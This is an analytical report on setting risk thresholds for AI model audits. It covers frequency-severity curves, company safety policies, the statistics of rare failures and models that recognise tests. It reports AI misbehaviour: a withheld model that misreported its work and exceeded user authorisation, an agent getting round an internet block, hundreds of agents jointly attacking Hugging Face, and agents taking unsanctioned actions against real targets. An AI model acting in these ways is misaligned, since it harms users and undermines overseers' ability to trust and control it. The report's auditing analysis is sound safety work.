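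Companies also have an incentive to produce low estimates. To counter this, Koessler and colleagues suggest asking separate assessors about each step of an attack, such as acquiring a pathogen and releasing it, so that no one can adjust their answers to reach a desired total. But if an attack has five steps and each assessor's estimate is half the true probability, the combined estimate will be 32 times too low. For now, Koessler and colleagues would let risk thresholds inform decisions without determining them. For example, a company that exceeded a threshold might have to notify its board or run further tests.

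### The 2025 recommendations on intolerable risk

*Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (Raman, Madkour and colleagues, 2025) also recommends that companies estimate both likelihood and impact. It advises mapping the likelihood of intolerable outcomes against their severity, as a limit line does, but doesn't prescribe a standard severity scale or definite probabilities. Where data are scarce, it recommends that companies "err on the side of safety" and accept thresholds that are good rather than perfect.

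They also disagree with the usual focus on catastrophes. The first draft of their recommendations, from November 2024, covered only malicious uses of a model's capabilities. After workshops with people from industry, government and universities, they added harms that build up over many uses, such as discrimination and economic disruption. Suppose a recruitment model handles 100 million applications and wrongly rejects one applicant in 1,000. It harms 100,000 people, but each rejection is a separate event with one victim, so a limit on large accidents would not cover them. If that total is intolerable, a company needs to consider the sum of small harms as well as the size of the worst event.

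### The European code of practice

The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, part of its 2025 code of practice for general-purpose AI, gives developers of the most advanced models a voluntary way to meet some of their duties under the EU's AI Act. Developers who sign it agree to estimate the probability and severity of harm for each systemic risk, meaning a large-scale risk specific to the most advanced models. They may do this in numbers or in words, so "probability: unlikely" and "impact: high" would be enough, even though nobody could calculate an expected harm from those labels.

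Developers normally decide whether a risk is acceptable by assigning it to a tier. They must define the tiers by capabilities and may add estimates of risk. This makes capabilities the main test, as Koessler and colleagues had advised. According to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, developers set their own risk tolerance but must do so in advance, so they cannot adjust it just before a release.

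Developers must also include a safety margin to account for improvements in the model after testing, tests that fail to bring out its full abilities, and safeguards that people get around. The acceptance rule requires only that this margin be "appropriate for the systemic risk". Developers could choose a larger margin when more people could die at once or when the harm would be permanent, but the rule does not require them to.

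A margin can easily lead to double counting. Suppose a company accepts a risk of 1 in 10,000 but approves only models with an estimated risk of at most 1 in 100,000, because its estimates could be too low by a factor of ten. If the auditor has already multiplied the best estimate by ten to be careful, a model will pass only if the best estimate is at most 1 in 1,000,000. The company would then be a hundred times stricter than its own threshold, and might not know it. The code helps because developers have to give the European AI Office details of their margins when they justify a release.

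The code's introductory recitals apply the precautionary principle to systemic risks for which scientific data do not yet allow a complete assessment. From this, the European Commission concludes only that developers identifying risks should consider how fast people are adopting AI and where research is heading. Considering these factors can lead developers to identify additional risks, but it doesn't require them to assume the worst case, which HSE's assessors may do for a chemical that might cause cancer.

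A developer may release a model only if each systemic risk and the overall risk are acceptable. Otherwise, it must restrict, withhold or withdraw the model as necessary, add safeguards and reassess the risks.

### What twelve companies wrote

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored twelve companies' safety policies against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The median score was 18%, and the highest, Anthropic's, was 34%. The scores measure written commitments rather than what companies did in practice, and some of the scoring was subjective.

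No company scored even 25% for defining how much risk it would tolerate. Several described the harm they wanted to prevent, but none combined its severity with an acceptable probability:

| Company | Harm described in its policy | Score for the description |
|---|---|---|
| Meta | A list of catastrophic outcomes, such as widespread economic damage from large-scale fraud | 75% |
| OpenAI | Death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage | At least 50% |
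| xAI | More than 100 deaths or over $1 billion in damage from weapons of mass destruction or cyberterrorism | 50% |
| Google DeepMind | "Severe harm", without a definition | 10% |

OpenAI and xAI have each specified a number of deaths (N) but no frequency (F). HSE's criterion for Canvey Island specified both, 50 deaths and once in 5,000 years. Without a frequency, we can't tell whether a company would accept a 1 in 100 chance of the harm it describes or only a 1 in a million chance.

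If we assume that each company regards the two conditions in its definition as equally bad, xAI's figures imply about $10 million per death, while OpenAI's imply roughly $100 million per person killed or gravely injured. The companies probably chose round numbers without meaning to put a value on lives.

A cut-off like xAI's is a crude form of scale aversion that gives extra weight to large accidents in one sudden step. The definition covers one attack that kills 101 people but not ten that kill 90 each, unless the company counts the ten together. Companies can have other policies for harms below the cut-off.

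Two of the policies, OpenAI's and Meta's, select the risks to track partly by whether the harm would be "instantaneous or irremediable". This criterion doesn't set how much more a permanent harm counts than a repairable one, and a sudden harm can meet it even if it is repairable. Anthropic's 2026 risk report went somewhat further, with separate arguments about reversible and irreversible threats.

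For an alignment audit, the largest gap concerns models that act against their developers' intentions. xAI set no tolerance for loss of control. Google DeepMind declined to set acceptance criteria for misalignment because it considered its thresholds for that risk exploratory. Companies' fullest statements about tolerable harm usually concerned people misusing a model, so an auditor who finds that the model itself misbehaves has less to compare the finding with.

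Commitments to halt development when safeguards prove inadequate were also weak, and Stelling and colleagues scored no company above 50% on them. xAI said only that it "may temporarily fully shut down" a system whose risks were "material and unjustifiable". OpenAI promised to halt development at critical capability levels but did not address withdrawing a model already in use.

### Measuring risk against what already exists

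OpenAI and Anthropic also reserved the option to relax their safeguards if a competitor released a similarly dangerous model without such safeguards. Anthropic argued that in such a case "the incremental increase in risk attributable to us would be small". This reasoning, known as marginal risk, is sensible for some decisions. For example, withholding a model may prevent little harm if criminals can already get the same help elsewhere.

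But if every company reasons this way, the total risk can keep growing. Suppose each new release adds 10% to the existing risk, and developers consider that acceptable. After 20 releases, the risk is almost seven times as high, although no single increase seemed important. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) calls this a "boiling frog" dynamic. It also notes that companies use different baselines, including human performance, their own previous model and competitors' models, so two companies that both report a small increase may mean different things.

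Koessler and colleagues would at least state the increase in absolute terms. A 5% rise in deaths from heart attacks means far more deaths than a 5% rise in deaths from shark attacks. Likewise, a model that doubles a one-in-a-billion chance of disaster may add less expected harm than one that makes a common fault 1% more frequent, depending on how severe the disaster and the fault are.

### Limits on a rate alone

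Some companies set numerical limits on how often a model may behave in a certain way during a test. In its 2025 risk management framework, xAI accepted a model if it answered fewer than 1 in 20 restricted queries and was dishonest less than half the time on an honesty benchmark. Such limits are easy to check, but they don't account for severity, because a trivial lie counts the same as one that hides a serious security breach.

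In the weighted sum, this is an exponent of zero. Since N^0 is 1 for every N, each event counts the same regardless of how much harm it does. Under a limit of 1 in 10,000 sessions, model A from the first section would fail because it misbehaves in one session in 1,000. Model B would pass because it misbehaves in one in 10 million, although the two have the same expected harm. With 10 million sessions a year, the limit would allow either model 1,000 incidents, which would cause 1,000 units of harm from A but 10 million from B.

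A rate limit makes more sense when all the cases in a test are about equally serious. A company could also account for severity by setting separate limits for different kinds of query, with a lower one for help with weapons than for help with shoplifting. xAI's dishonesty limit of 1 in 2 applies to performance on a benchmark, which can put a model under pressure that ordinary users rarely apply, so it doesn't mean that xAI would accept a lie in every second conversation. Someone still has to work out what the limit implies for real use.

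### From many risks to one verdict

In their April 2026 review, Ziosi and colleagues conclude that AI companies still mostly use capabilities in place of risk. Some companies stop a release when a model reaches a capability threshold, while others require stronger safeguards at each successive threshold. Companies also often leave out the safety margins that regulators call for.

They found even less agreement on how to combine several risks. Established methods include a weighted sum, and a rule that a new risk is acceptable if the developer has reduced other risks by at least as much. Under that rule, a company could accept slightly more deception from a model that had become much less willing to help with cyberattacks. But the harms from AI range from deaths and financial losses to discrimination and the loss of public trust, and people may not agree on a common scale for them. Established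 methods have hardly been tested on such varied harms.

Ziosi and colleagues also consider it unclear whether one unacceptable risk should make the whole model unacceptable. For companies that have signed the European code, it does, because every systemic risk must be acceptable. But risks that are acceptable separately may be unacceptable together. If a company accepts ten independent risks, each with a 1 in 10,000 chance of leading to disaster in a given year, the chance that at least one does is about 1 in 1,000 a year. The code requires companies to judge the overall risk but doesn't say how, so two companies with the same ten estimates could reach opposite conclusions.

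They also doubt cost-benefit comparisons when uncertainty is high and many harms are hard to put into numbers. Another method, robust decision making, tests each option against many possible futures instead of one set of probabilities. Planners use it for climate and disaster risks, but it is largely untested for decisions about frontier AI.

### Anthropic's verdicts in 2026

In its system cards, Anthropic considers both how well its models behave on average and their rare severe acts. According to hugobowne's summary, the company judged Claude Mythos Preview to be its best-aligned model but probably also its riskiest, because it was more capable.

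Even without scale aversion, better average behaviour is not enough to show that a new model poses less risk. If the new model misbehaves half as often as the old one, but its greater abilities make each incident three times as harmful, expected harm rises by 50%.

In assessing Claude Opus 5, Anthropic took into account that the model had got around restrictions only to finish the user's task. Motive can affect expected harm, because a model with its own hidden goal might do something much worse in a situation the auditors did not test. But a model that breaks rules to finish its work can still cause great damage if a user gives it a task it can complete only by breaking important rules. Evidence that the model was only trying to finish its task therefore lowers the estimated chance of some disasters more than others.

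When Anthropic later raised its assessment from "very low" to "low", it cited increased uncertainty. An ordinary average can again account for this. Suppose an auditor used to believe that a severe act happened once in 10 million sessions, and now thinks there is a 10% chance that the true rate is one in 100,000. The average rate rises by a factor of about eleven, even though the auditor still thinks the lower rate is probably correct.

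Capability, motive and uncertainty are all reasons to revise an estimate of harm, so citing them doesn't show that Anthropic counts one large loss as worse than many small ones with the same total. But Anthropic did not attach numbers to these reasons, so they don't rule out that it gives large losses extra weight. The word "low" doesn't resolve this question, because Anthropic applied it to both Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Mythos 5.1 despite their very different sandbox results.

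### Why OpenAI withheld GPT-6.1 Astra

In September 2026, OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra over safety concerns. It had planned to release the model in October. Rai (2026) reports in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* that the model was more deceptive than its predecessor, did not always report accurately what it had done, and went beyond what users had authorised without checking with them. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said that it "didn't quite meet the bar" on staying within scope and on how it described its work to users.

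Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch after safety tests* describes the model's progress on another problem, "model laziness", where a model stops before finishing a task. This progress and the model's faults may be connected, because a model that keeps going when it meets an obstacle may also keep going when it should ask permission. Jain said the right balance was difficult to find. OpenAI did not let the improvement make up for the faults, but in the press accounts Jain gave no rule for how much extra overreach a given gain in persistence would have justified.

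She also gave no rates or estimate of harm. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* says the model "occasionally" went ahead without permission and sometimes relied on external tools when this was unsafe. That could describe mild faults in one task in 50 or dangerous faults in one task in 100,000. We can't tell whether OpenAI withheld the model because its faults were common, because a few were severe, or because it was worse than the model before it. We also can't say that OpenAI was stricter than Anthropic, which released Opus 5 despite similar rare acts, since the two companies have not published comparable figures.

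The false reports might deserve more concern than their direct harm suggests, because they can turn repairable mistakes into permanent ones. A user can restore wrongly deleted files from a backup if the model reports the deletion, but if the model claims that everything went well, the user may not notice until the backup is gone too. An auditor can include this effect in the severity estimate. Jain's published remarks do not show whether OpenAI reasoned this way.

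The case also shows how far a judgement of a model's behaviour can differ from a judgement of its capabilities. Earlier that month, according to Mint, OpenAI had announced that the previous model, GPT-6 Astra, had reached its "critical" level in cybersecurity. It could find unknown security flaws and attack well-protected systems without human help if it had the right tools and access. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra but withheld its successor because of concerns about whether the newer model stayed within its instructions and told the truth about its actions.

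The published reasons for withholding GPT-6.1 Astra concern that model's own test results, not an incident on 20 September in which an OpenAI agent in training got round a block on internet access and contacted a public chatbot. OpenAI said that the agent was a different model. The incident led the company to pause training and other work involving tools for its most capable models.

Withholding a model is usually a reversible decision, and here OpenAI expected to learn from it. Engadget's *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior* reports that the company will look for the cause of the problems, train the same underlying model further and use it for later versions of GPT-6. Users could keep using GPT-6 Astra in the meantime, so they lost only the improvements. Under those conditions, even a company that cared only about expected harm and benefit could have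 good reason to wait.

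## Estimating frequency and severity from an AI audit

OpenAI did not publish rates for the faults that kept GPT-6.1 Astra from release, so nobody outside the company can place them on an F-N curve. To draw the curve, an auditor has to turn test results into a yearly frequency of real events and estimate how much harm each event would do.

### From test results to a curve

Suppose auditors run 4,000 test sessions, and in eight of them the model deletes data without permission. With made-up figures for the rest, the steps look like this:

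| Step | Estimate | Main source of error |
|---|---|---|
| Rate in tests | 8 in 4,000, or 1 in 500 sessions | Too few events |
| Rate in use | 1 in 500,000, if one real session in 1,000 resembles the tests | Tests that differ from real use |
| Exposure | 10 million sessions a year, so 20 deletions | Use that grows or changes after release |
| Severity | 10 units in 90% of cases, 1,000 in 9%, 10,000 in 1% | Guesses about what a simulated act would do in reality |

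The curve then shows 20 deletions a year causing at least 10 units of harm, 2 a year causing at least 1,000 and 0.2 a year causing at least 10,000. Expected harm is 3,980 units a year, and about half of it comes from the worst 1% of deletions. The auditors saw only eight deletions, which is too few to measure that 1%. They would have to estimate it from other sources, such as surveys of how many companies lack backups.

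Eight events are also too few to estimate the rate precisely. The true rate in tests could easily be anywhere from about 1 in 1,200 to 1 in 250, even if the judge model classified every session correctly.

Researchers have checked the step from tests to use most directly. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) used about 1.3 million conversations with OpenAI's models. They cut off each conversation after a user message, had a newer model write the next reply, and counted how often the replies showed each of 20 kinds of misbehaviour. After release, they counted again in real conversations. Over three releases, the forecasts were generally within a factor of two to five of the real rates.

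The largest forecasting error for GPT-5.4 involved a fault in which the model used its browser as a calculator while acting as if it had searched the web. The real rate was 35.2 cases per 100,000 replies, about 21 times the forecast of 1.7. Williams and colleagues traced most of their large errors to differences between the simulated and real environments. Assuming that each rate would stay the same as for the previous model worked about as well overall as simulation, but simulation did better for faults whose rates changed by at least half.

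These forecasts covered ordinary ChatGPT conversations but not business accounts or coding agents. A model that can delete a company's records is more likely to be working in one of the excluded settings.

An auditor can misestimate exposure simply by mismatching units. One coding session can involve hundreds of actions, so multiplying a rate per action by the number of sessions could underestimate the yearly frequency a hundredfold. People also use models in ways developers did not plan for, and Ziosi and colleagues describe the methods for anticipating misuse as immature.

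The damage an act happened to do can be a poor guide to its severity. In July 2026, AI agents that the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) was testing took 19 unsanctioned actions directed at real people and organisations. AISI's *Incident Report* says that it found no resulting harm, but that in several cases the margin between failure and success was narrow. An auditor who recorded a severity of zero would miss that the lack of harm was partly luck. If an attempt would do 10,000 units of harm when it succeeds, and one in five succeeds, ten attempts a year belong on the curve as two events a year of 10,000 units each.

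### How many sessions it takes to see a rare fault

If a fault has a probability p per session, the chance of seeing it at least once in n independent sessions is 1 − (1 − p)^n. For models A and B from the first section, whose faults occur once in 1,000 and once in 10 million sessions, this gives:

| Test sessions | Chance of seeing A's fault | Chance of seeing B's fault |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 63% | 0.01% |
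| 3,200 | 96% | 0.03% |
| 1 million | practically 100% | 10% |
| 30 million | practically 100% | 95% |

An audit of 1,000 sessions will therefore probably catch A and almost certainly miss B, although both do the same expected harm.

A clean result sets an upper limit on the rate. At 95% confidence, the limit is the rate p at which there would be only a 5% chance of all n sessions being clean. Solving (1 − p)^n = 0.05 gives a p of about 3/n. To show that B's rate is no higher than 1 in 10 million, an auditor would need about 30 million clean sessions, as many as B's users have in three years.

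Anthropic's broadest test of Claude Opus 5 had about 3,200 sessions. If a severe fault appeared in none of them, the auditor could rule out only rates above about 1 in 1,070. At that rate, with B's exposure and severity, the model would cause about 9,400 incidents and 94 million units of harm a year, compared with B's 10,000 units. The sessions came from only about 1,600 scenario descriptions. If a fault depends on the scenario, a second session from the same description adds little information, and the real limit is closer to 1 in 530.

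Running 30 million sessions would also help little without a very accurate judge. If B's rate were 1 in 10 million, those sessions would contain about three real incidents, but a judge that wrongly flagged one session in 10,000 would produce 3,000 false alarms.

### Extrapolating to rarer behaviour

Researchers have tried to estimate how often rare harms occur by measuring their probabilities instead of waiting for them to happen. A language model picks its words partly at random, so the same request can produce a harmless answer 9,999 times and a harmful one once. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) estimated the probability of a harmful answer for each request in a test set and found that the highest probability in a set grows in a regular way as the set gets larger.

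Suppose the worst of 100 requests has a one in a million chance of producing the behaviour, and the worst of 1,000 has a 1 in 10,000 chance. The natural logarithms of these probabilities are −13.8 and −9.2, so a tenfold larger set brought the logarithm a third of the way to zero. The method assumes that this continues:

| Requests | Logarithm of the highest probability | Highest probability |
|---|---|---|
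| 100 | −13.8 | 1 in a million |
| 1,000 | −9.2 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 10,000 | −6.1 | about 1 in 460 |
| 100,000 | −4.1 | about 1 in 60 |

Jones and colleagues fitted the trend to the ten highest values in the test set. When they used 900 requests to forecast results for 90,000, 86% of their forecasts about dangerous chemical and biological information were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across all their settings for this kind of misuse, forecasts for the single worst request were within a factor of ten 72% of the time. These forecasts were too low 34% of the time, while a simpler method's were too low 72% of the time.

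Accuracy within a factor of ten is good for such rare behaviour, but it isn't enough to tell whether A or B has the higher expected harm. If B's estimated rate could be ten times too high or too low, its expected harm could be anything from a tenth of A's to ten times A's. The researchers also extrapolated by at most a factor of 1,000, whereas estimating a year of B's use from 3,200 sessions means extrapolating by a factor of about 3,100. They assumed that requests during use would resemble those in the test, and they tested power-seeking and other misaligned actions only with multiple-choice questions.

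When the probability of a harmful answer to a request is very small, measuring it takes many samples. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) reduced the number needed by altering a model's internal activations so that it gave harmful answers more often, then correcting for the change. For example, if the altered model answers harmfully in half of its samples, and the original is 5,000 times less likely to give those answers, the estimated rate for the original is 0.5/5,000, or 1 in 10,000.

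With this method, 500 samples were enough to estimate probabilities of around 1 in 10,000. At that rate, 500 ordinary samples would contain no harmful answers about 95% of the time. But the method requires access to the model's weights and a judge that recognises harmful answers. Angell and colleagues tried it only on fairly small open models answering single requests.

The researchers also found that a small change in wording can matter more than the precision of any one estimate. For one model and one request, the riskiest of 25 ordinary rewordings raised the probability of a harmful answer from about 1 in 200 billion to about 1 in 670. An auditor who measured only the original wording would get a precise estimate but learn almost nothing about the risk in real use. Sampling many requests helps, and the researchers could predict the worst cases among unseen rewordings fairly well from the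 ones they had measured.

Even the ranking of two models can depend on how many times the auditor samples each request. Llama-3.1-8B at first gave harmful answers to fewer requests than Qwen2.5-7B, but after 1,000 samples per request it had given harmful answers to more.

### Uncertainty already raises expected harm

If there is a 10% chance that a rate estimated at 1 in 10 million is really 1 in 100,000, the average rate is about eleven times the estimate. Model B's expected harm is then 109,000 units a year, compared with 10,000 for model A, so an auditor can rank B as worse without giving large accidents any extra weight.

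This extra harm comes almost entirely from the less likely rate, so an auditor can reduce it by testing for that rate in particular. If every session is clean, the estimates change as follows:

| Clean sessions | Probability that the rate is 1 in 100,000 | Expected harm a year |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 109,000 units |
| 3,000 | 9.7% | 106,000 units |
| 300,000 | 0.6% | 15,600 units |
| 1 million | below 0.001% | 10,000 units |

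An audit of 3,000 clean sessions hardly changes the estimate of harm, but 300,000 clean sessions remove most of the extra harm from it. That is a hundredth of the number needed to confirm a rate of 1 in 10 million directly. The smaller number is enough only because the auditor believes that just two rates are possible. If 1 in a million were also plausible, 300,000 clean sessions would do little to exclude it.

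Uncertainty raises expected harm above the best guess even when that guess is as likely to be too high as too low. If the true value is equally likely to be three times the best guess or a third of it, the average is 5/3, or about 1.67, times the best guess. With independent errors of this size in all four steps from test to curve, expected harm is (5/3)^4, or about 7.7, times the product of the best guesses. An auditor who used averages at each step has already included this increase, and adding it again would double-count it.

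### Copies that fail together

The arithmetic so far treats sessions as independent, but copies of one model share their faults. Suppose a company runs 1,000 copies, each with a 1 in 1,000 chance per year of failing and doing one unit of harm.

| | Copies fail independently | Copies all fail together |
|---|---|---|
| Expected harm a year | 1 unit | 1 unit |
| Typical event | 1 unit, about once a year | 1,000 units, once in 1,000 years |
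| Chance of a year without failures | 37% | 99.9% |

Both cases lie on the neutral line F = 1/N. A line with a slope of −2 through the independent case would allow an event of 1,000 units only once in a million years, so the joint failure would be a thousand times more frequent than that line allows.

Correlation can also raise expected harm when copies check each other's work. If one copy makes a dangerous error in one task in 1,000, and a second copy independently misses one such error in 1,000, an error gets through in one task in a million. If the same weakness causes both the error and the failure to notice it, an error gets through in one task in 1,000.

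Many agents failed together in July 2026, when OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data, during a test of hacking ability. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by the AI evaluation organisation METR, reports that OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents and meant to keep them isolated, but about 1,200 came into contact with one another and about 700 of those took part in the attack. If each of the 1,200 had independently had a 10% chance of joining, about 120 would have taken part, and 700 would have been practically impossible.

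The participation rate an auditor calculates for the attack depends on which agents they count. About 58% of the agents in contact took part, but if there were 30,000 agents in total, only about 2% did. Among the 533 agents that had been in contact for at least four hours before the attack, over 90% joined. A forecast for another setting would need both the chance that agents make contact and the chance that those in contact join. On an F-N curve, the attack is one event with the combined harm of everything the agents did. Counting it as 700 small events would wrongly place it at the high-frequency, low-severity end.

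The agents' behaviour may have had causes other than a shared disposition. About 95% of the agents involved were copies of one internal research model, but they were also asking each other for help, and many had been given impossible tasks. One researcher told METR that the agents had been trained to collaborate in certain cases, which might explain their behaviour. Auditors who test one copy at a time can measure how often it misbehaves alone, but not how quickly others would follow.

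The investigators had a similar problem. They had so much material that they relied on copies of GPT-5.6 Sol to analyse it, and about 5% of the agents involved were copies of that same model. They noticed no lies in the analysis but could not rule them out.

### When one act is evidence of a disposition

Suppose an audit of 3,000 sessions turns up a single severe act. It may be a freak event, or the model may be disposed to act that way whenever a certain kind of situation arises. If the model has that disposition, many more incidents would occur in use.

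Even one severe act in a small audit is strong evidence that such acts are not extremely rare. To weigh that evidence, an auditor can compare how likely the act would be with and without a disposition to commit it. Suppose there was a 1% chance before the audit that the model had a disposition to commit such an act once in 1,000 sessions, and that otherwise it would do so once in 10 million. In 3,000 sessions, a model with the disposition has a 95% chance of showing the act at least once, and a model without it has a 0.03% chance. After seeing the act, the auditor should put the probability of the disposition at about 97%.

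The conclusion changes if the auditors designed the scenarios to provoke the act. If almost any model would commit it once in 1,000 such sessions, they learn nothing about this model from seeing it once, and the probability stays at 1%. To find out whether this is so, they need results from other models in the same scenarios.

AISI's test allows a comparison of this kind. It ran one hacking challenge 122 times with seven models:

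| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned acts | Acts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 17 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 2 |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0 |

If Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol were equally prone to such acts and all runs were independent, a difference at least this large in the same direction would arise less than 2% of the time. But the runs were not independent, since the acts came mainly from one sustained line of activity by a single agent, and later agents found and used things it had left behind. The 17 acts are therefore much weaker evidence than 17 separate ones would be. GPT-5.6 Sol's single run is weaker evidence still, because it is compatible with a true rate from below 0.1% to about 15%.

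AISI adds that it cannot yet say how likely such behaviour is in other contexts. It had given the agents open internet access and switched off the developers' filters against hacking. In some runs, faulty instructions also led the agent to believe that it could not solve the task within the rules. But some agents misbehaved even though they could have solved the task as intended.

The next test is to repeat the scenario. If the act recurs in 30 of 100 repetitions, the model tends to do this in that situation. If it never recurs, its rate is probably below 3%, which could still be high enough to matter in deployment. Rewording the scenario shows whether the tendency depends on the exact wording.

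How long the act lasted also matters. A single harmful answer can happen by chance. Angell and colleagues sent Llama-3.1-8B each of their harmful requests 10,000 times and got at least one harmful answer for 74% of the requests. An agent that keeps going for days has many opportunities to stop. If it had ten, with an even chance of stopping at each, it would continue past all of them only about once in 1,000 times.

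An agent's reasons for a behaviour can show where else it might appear. In the Hugging Face attack, agents recognised that they were going beyond their task, but they thought joining would help the other agents, whom they were generally inclined to help. That inclination could also cause trouble in tasks unrelated to hacking. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR proposed that companies investigate the motives behind the most serious incidents and how training produced them. METR's own investigation did not cover whether the attack was part of a broader pattern, so we cannot tell from its counts alone how widespread the inclination is.

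### Models that recognise a test

All these estimates assume that a model behaves the same way in tests as in use, but models can usually distinguish the two. When Williams and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 to classify records of its own sessions, it labelled at least 98.9% of those from traditional tests as tests, compared with only 5.38% of real conversations.

A model that recognises a test when asked does not necessarily behave differently because of it. *SayDo* (2026), a benchmark in which language models control simulated robots, reports that DeepSeek V4.1 Flash acted unsafely in 24% of hazardous tasks where its reasoning showed that it suspected a test, and in 39% of the others. If suspicion caused the whole difference, a test that the model always recognised would understate the rate of unsafe action by a factor of about 1.6. That error is small compared with the others in this section,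 and the benchmark found no systematic influence of suspicion on outcomes.

*Xeno-Interpretability* (2026) also cites some experimental evidence that explicit reasoning about being tested could reduce covert actions, and that removing that reasoning could increase them.

The error could be much larger for a model that misbehaves only when it detects no test. If such a model detects 99 of every 100 tests, its measured rate will be a hundred times too low. Thirty million clean sessions would then count as only 300,000, and the auditor could rule out only rates above 1 in 100,000. If the model detects every test, no number of clean sessions would help. Extrapolation has the same limit, because it starts from probabilities measured in tests.

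Auditors can't assume that a model will mention it when it suspects it is being tested. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) compares how often a model mentions being tested in safety tests and in real use, but warns that silence is not evidence that the model is unaware. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026), a study of 37 open models, argues that safety claims based on benchmarks can mislead unless they specify which kind of awareness they measure.

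A model's awareness that it is being tested can also make a measured rate too high. *EvalDetectBench* (2026) points out that a model may behave badly because it has detected that it is in a simulation, where its actions have no consequences. In one of the robot tasks, a model reasoned that it was in a simulated test and that refusing might be correct, but it decided that it was probably meant to pour and did so.

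AISI cannot be certain to what extent its agents believed they were in a fictional scenario. If they did believe it, their actions are weaker evidence of whether they would knowingly harm people. But the people they targeted were real, so to estimate expected harm, the auditor would also need to know how often a deployed model might mistake a real situation for a fictional one.

Simulated conversations based on real ones reduce the problem, since GPT-5.2 showed signs of test awareness in them at rates within a factor of 2.6 of those in real use. They would still probably miss B's fault, because a million of them would have only a 10% chance of containing it. Williams and colleagues suggest sampling more of the conversations in which failures are likely, then correcting for the oversampling. This could still miss a fault that appears only with abilities the previous model lacked, because the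 old conversations would contain no occasion for it.

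## Rules for an audit verdict compared

Even an auditor who knew exactly how often a model does harm, and how much, would need a rule for turning those figures into a verdict. Models A and B from the first section have the same expected harm, but A causes 10,000 one-unit incidents a year and B causes a single 10,000-unit incident. One argument for ranking B below A starts from how regulators treat industrial accidents.

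### The argument from regulation

The argument has four premises:

1. Regulators count large accidents for more than their expected deaths.
2. They are right to do so.
3. Their reasons also hold for the misbehaviour of AI models.
4. The audit verdict is the place to apply the extra weight.

Regulators give this argument only patchy support. The Dutch limit on the frequency of chemical plant accidents falls with the square of the number of deaths, but Dutch cost-benefit analyses of floods counted every death equally, and HSE's line for large accidents was neutral. British regulators do still have a cost test. HSE expects a company that claims a safety measure would be grossly disproportionate to have considered both individual risk and the severity of a major accident, but it has no formula for this judgment. *Regulating duties to reduce risks to ALARP* (2025), from the Office for Nuclear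 Regulation (ONR), repeats rough factors from the Sizewell B inquiry that are close to HSE's own, about 2 for low risks to the public and around 10 for high ones. British practice is therefore a precedent for spending more to prevent a serious accident, but not for reporting a higher risk than the estimate.

As for the second premise, further harm such as lost trust should be counted in the severity, so only the belief that 100 deaths together are worse in themselves than 100 separate deaths can justify an exponent. Most of the surveys suggest that the public doesn't hold this belief, so an auditor can't simply adopt it on the public's behalf.

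The reasons also apply unevenly to AI. The argument about what a community can absorb applies to a permanent loss of control, but it applies poorly to B, because when one company loses its records, others can usually serve its customers. Copies of a model share faults, which makes large joint failures more likely, but that changes the F-N curve and is no reason to weight it differently.

Even if the regulators' reasons hold for AI, it doesn't follow that an auditor should apply them. Rasmussen's team estimated the risk of nuclear accidents and left society to judge whether it was acceptable, and HSE took its limit for large accidents from a decision by ministers. Anyone who wants to model audits on accident regulation has to explain why auditors should decide what risk is acceptable as well as estimate it.

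Someone could drop the appeal to regulators and hold that one large loss is worse than many small ones, but they would still have to choose a rule.

### Five rules applied to A and B

The first three rules are expected harm, a weighted sum (under which B counts 10,000^(α−1) times as much as A), and a limit line.

The fourth rule is a veto, which fails any model that commits an act on a list of irreversible acts, however rarely. The list might include the model copying itself to an outside computer or destroying data that nobody can restore.

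The fifth rule applies the three British risk bands to a model. The model fails if its risk is above the upper limit and passes if its risk is below the lower one. In between, the developer has an ALARP duty to add safeguards.

| Rule | Result for A and B | What the auditor has to know |
|---|---|---|
| Expected harm | Equal | Rates, exposure and average severity |
| Weighted sum | B is about 40 times as bad with α = 1.4 and 10,000 times as bad with α = 2 | Rates, exposure, the spread of severities, α, and what counts as one event |
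| Limit line | Both pass on F = 10,000/N; only A passes on a steeper line through A's point | The whole curve, and the height and slope of the line |
| Veto | Depends on the list and on which acts turn up in the audit | The list, and how to recognise the acts on it |
| Three bands with ALARP | The same band, if the limits apply to expected harm | Expected harm, both limits, the cost and effect of each safeguard, and the disproportion factor |

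The veto needs no estimate of severity, which is an advantage for an act such as an escape, where any estimate of expected harm may be little more than a guess. But the result depends on the wording of the list. Suppose the list includes "deletes a user's only copy of a file without permission". A does this once in 1,000 sessions, so an audit of 3,000 sessions has a 95% chance of catching A but only a 0.03% chance of catching B. A veto written with B in mind would therefore usually fail A and pass B.

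Under the three bands, the result for A and B depends on what safeguards exist and what they cost. British operators also have duties that a pass or fail would not show. ONR treats the ALARP duty as separate from the bands, so an operator must reduce even a broadly acceptable risk where this is reasonably practicable, although inspectors will rarely press for it. A risk can also remain unacceptable after the operator has done everything practicable. A developer that stopped reducing risk as soon as its model fell below the lower limit would be following a weaker rule than the British one.

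### How the rules go wrong

How an auditor divides up incidents can change the result. Suppose B's incident destroys the records of ten departments, and the auditor reports ten losses of 1,000 units instead of one loss of 10,000. Expected harm stays the same, but the weighted sum falls to 40% with α = 1.4 and to 10% with α = 2. On a limit line through A with a slope of −2, B now exceeds its limit by a factor of 1,000 instead of 10,000.

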